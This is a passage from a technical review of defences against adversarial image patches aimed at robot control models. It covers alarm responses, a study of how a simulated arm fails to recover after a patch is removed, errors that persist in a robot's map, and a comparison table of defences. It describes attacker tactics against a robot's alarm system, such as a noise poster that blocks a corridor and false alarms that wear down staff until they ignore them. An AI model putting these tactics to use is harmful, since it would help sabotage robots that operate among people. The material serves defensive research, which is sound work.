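Stopping is usually safer for a wheeled robot, but it is also more disruptive. Six five-second stops would add half a minute to a one-minute run. Stopping also gives the attacker an easier goal, because a pattern only has to set off the alarm, not mislead the control model. Horiba and colleagues' first alarm reacted to random noise, which anyone can print. If a robot stopped whenever that alarm went off, a poster of random noise could block a corridor for as long as it hung there. An attacker could also set off false alarms for a week, until the staff stopped responding, and then put up a working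 patch.

Slowing down limits this kind of sabotage, because the robot still gets through. It also gives a slow defence time to work. At 0.25 metres per second, a robot waiting 5.85 seconds for RECLAIM's full search would stop within 1.5 metres instead of 6.1. A fast alarm could check every frame and trigger the slow search only when needed. But slowing down also keeps the patch in view for longer.

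Looking again from another angle helps with clustered false alarms, because the new view differs more from the first than the next frame does. If the object turns out to be harmless, the robot could mark the spot on its map and ignore later alarms there, but an attacker could then replace the object with a patch.

A person can settle some cases immediately from a photograph because a square of coloured noise on a television is obvious, but a patch that looks like an ordinary picture is harder to spot. Nobody could answer several false alarms a minute, so the robot should ask a person only when its own checks give conflicting results.

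It seems reasonable to begin with responses that are easy to undo. On the first alarm, the robot could slow down and stop adding new labels to its map. If the alarm continued, it could take a second view, and stop or call a person only if that view was inconclusive. The closest test of this policy is the simulation by Malone and colleagues, in which a robot changed speed after ten alarms.

### Errors that outlast the patch

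Removing a patch doesn't return the robot to where it would have been without the attack. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the designers of EAD, measured how much this matters for a simulated robot arm. They put a digital patch from the EDPA attack, covering about 5% of the image, into the views from both of the arm's cameras. At chosen moments, they saved the simulation's state, removed the patch, and let the same control model, OpenVLA-OFT, continue with clean images.

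Timing started when the patch first had a clear effect, defined as changing the predicted movements more than almost all random patches did, twice in a row. The patch was apparently in view before then, because the arm was already recovering less often when timing started than it did after a random patch.

A low recovery rate could simply mean that any large disturbance is hard to recover from. Wu and colleagues therefore ran three comparisons from the same starting arrangements, with the same number of steps left:

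- In the first, a random pattern covered the same part of the image.
- In the second, a program added errors to the arm's movements that were as large as those the patch caused, but in a new random direction each time.
- In the third, the errors had the same size but kept one random direction throughout the run.

The table gives the share of runs in which the arm still completed its task after the disturbance ended. "Steady error" is the comparison with one fixed direction.

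| Time after onset | Long tasks: patch | Long tasks: steady error | Long tasks: random pattern | Goal tasks: patch | Goal tasks: steady error | Goal tasks: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 96.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 75.0% | 92.4% | 96.7% |
| 2 s | 36.2% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% |

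After two seconds of the patch, the arm recovered in 25 of 69 runs on the long tasks, compared with 60 of 69 after steady errors of the same size. Errors in changing directions did slightly less harm than steady ones, with recovery in 89.9% of runs on the long tasks and 93.3% on the Goal tasks. On all 20 tasks, the arm recovered at least as often after steady errors as after the patch. With no disturbance, the arm succeeded in every run in the comparison, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the failures.

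The older OpenVLA recovered even less often. Two seconds after onset, it completed 3.0% of the long tasks after an adversarial patch and 42.4% after a random pattern. This result comes from only 33 runs, and the two models are closely related.

The simulation's standard saved state left out the gripper's internal command, the last camera image and some details of the scene, so a resumed run could differ from the original before anyone had changed anything. Wu and colleagues saved the missing items as well and used only runs that replayed identically.

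### Why recovery fails and what helps

Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause, but their measurements narrow it down. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the arm ran out of steps. The patch therefore seems to put the arm in positions from which it can't finish in the time left, rather than do permanent damage. On the long tasks, the arm touched things in the scene for an average of 8.9 steps under the patch and 3.9 under the random pattern. There was almost no such contact on the Goal tasks, so bumping into things can't be the whole explanation.

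Under the patch, the errors kept pointing in much the same direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, successive errors scored 0.81 on the long tasks, against 0.37 under the random pattern. But the comparison with steady errors shows that a constant direction isn't enough to cause the harm. The patch may also suppress the model's attempts to correct the arm as it gets farther from the target, whereas the model can still react to a steady random push. These comparisons don't test that explanation.

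Wu and colleagues also tried to train the model to recover while the patch stayed in view. They collected situations caused by the attack and kept those in which the original model would succeed without the patch but fail with it. They trained a small set of added parameters to make the model respond to the patched image as it would to the clean one. The table shows success with patches not used in training, when these parameters became active 0.4 or 2 seconds after the attack began.

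| Training | Long tasks, 0.4 s | Long tasks, 2 s | Goal tasks, 0.4 s | Goal tasks, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary image changes | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Patches on normal runs | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Situations caused by the attack | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Training on situations caused by the attack did no better than training on images from normal runs with patches pasted in, and Wu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Timing mattered much more. Waiting an extra 1.6 seconds lowered the success rate by 27 percentage points on the long tasks and 49 on the Goal tasks. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 runs per trained model, and only from situations in which recovery was possible, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is large in both sets of tasks.

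These results make the defenses' running times a greater concern. PAD takes 2.4 seconds per step and RECLAIM's full search takes 5.85, both longer than the two seconds after which the arm usually failed to recover. In their own tests, the simulation was paused during the computation. A real arm would have to stand still or keep carrying out the movements the patch had corrupted. Waiting for three alarms in a row is much more practical because it takes only 0.2 seconds.

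The experiment tested one type of attack on two groups of simulated tasks, and the patch stayed in the same place in the image. A printed patch would leave the view when the robot turned away, so it could do less lasting harm, or more if it led the robot to a second patch.

### From the arm's position to the robot's map

A navigating robot that has taken a wrong turn can usually drive back, so its position may be easier to correct than a robot arm's. But its time is limited. A 100-step detour into the wrong wing uses a fifth of the 500 steps allowed in a standard object search, and the return trip uses more.

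An error can stay in the map even after the robot has driven back. The map may keep a false label, or the robot may mark a room as explored when the patch hid a television there, and never look there again. Removing the patch from later images does not correct either entry.

One remedy is to let later views outvote earlier ones. Suppose the detector reports a television in 80% of views when there is one and in 10% when there isn't. The map can keep a running score for each place, where a positive score means that a television is more likely than not, if both were equally likely at the start. Each detection adds

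$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 2.08,$$

and each view without one adds $\ln(0.2/0.9) \approx -1.50$. If a patch causes ten false detections, the score reaches 20.8, and the robot needs 14 clean views to bring it below zero. If the program caps the score at 4, three clean views are enough. The cap has a price, because a patch that hides a real television could erase it from the map just as quickly.

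The robot could also store the time and camera position for each map entry. When an alarm goes off, it could then withdraw the labels it had recorded since the suspicious object came into view, and mark the rooms it had searched in that period as unexplored. This would be particularly useful with a slow defence, which may raise the alarm only after the robot has updated its map. False alarms would cause extra searching, but they wouldn't stop the robot.

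Agents without a map have a similar problem if they feed past images or internal signals into each new decision. One deceptive view can keep influencing them until it drops out of that memory, and an engineer can't easily find and delete its effect.

Wu and colleagues' method could measure this in a simulated home. The experimenter would remove the patch partway through a search and continue from the same position twice, once with the map the robot had built so far and once with the map from a clean run. The difference between the two continuations would show how much of the harm comes from memory and how much from position. As with the gripper's command, the saved state would have to include everything that affects the next movement.

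### The main defences side by side

The times below come from different computers and tasks, so comparisons between them are only rough. None of these tests had a robot search an unfamiliar building for a goal, so none produced a navigation success rate or SPL.

| Defence | Task tested | Setting | Adaptive attack tried | Running time | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Finding people and objects | Photographs | Yes | 26 to 44 ms | Average precision |
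| PAD | Finding people; arm tasks | Photographs; simulation | Yes, but not through its segmentation model | 2.4 s or more | Average precision; task success |
| APEX | Finding people; arm tasks | Photographs and filmed patches; simulation | Partly | 6.3 to 9.2 s | Average precision; task success |
| PatchBlock | Labelling photographs; finding people | Photographs | No | 0.2 to 1.4 s on Jetson computers | Accuracy |
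| Ad_YOLO+ | Following a vehicle | Simulation | No | 56 ms | Detection accuracy |
| PBCAT | Finding people and objects | Photographs; four videos | Yes | No added delay expected | Average precision |
| Rein-EAD | Recognising faces and objects; finding cars | Simulation | Yes, except for cars | 11.5 ms per view, plus movement | Attack success rate; average precision |
| PatchCleanser | Labelling photographs | Photographs | Covered by proof within size limit | 79 to 672 ms | Certified accuracy |
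| CertVLA | Arm tasks | Simulation; real arm | Covered by proof in certified runs | None given; at least 64 model runs with 64 masks | Task success; certified success |
| RECLAIM | Arm tasks | Simulation | No | 0.55 s average, 5.85 s for a full search | Task success |
| SARF | Arm tasks | Simulation; real arm | Yes, one type | No added delay expected | Task failure rate |
| Arm-position check (Wang, Xu and Li) | Arm tasks | Simulation; real arm | Yes, two types | None given | Detection rate; task success |
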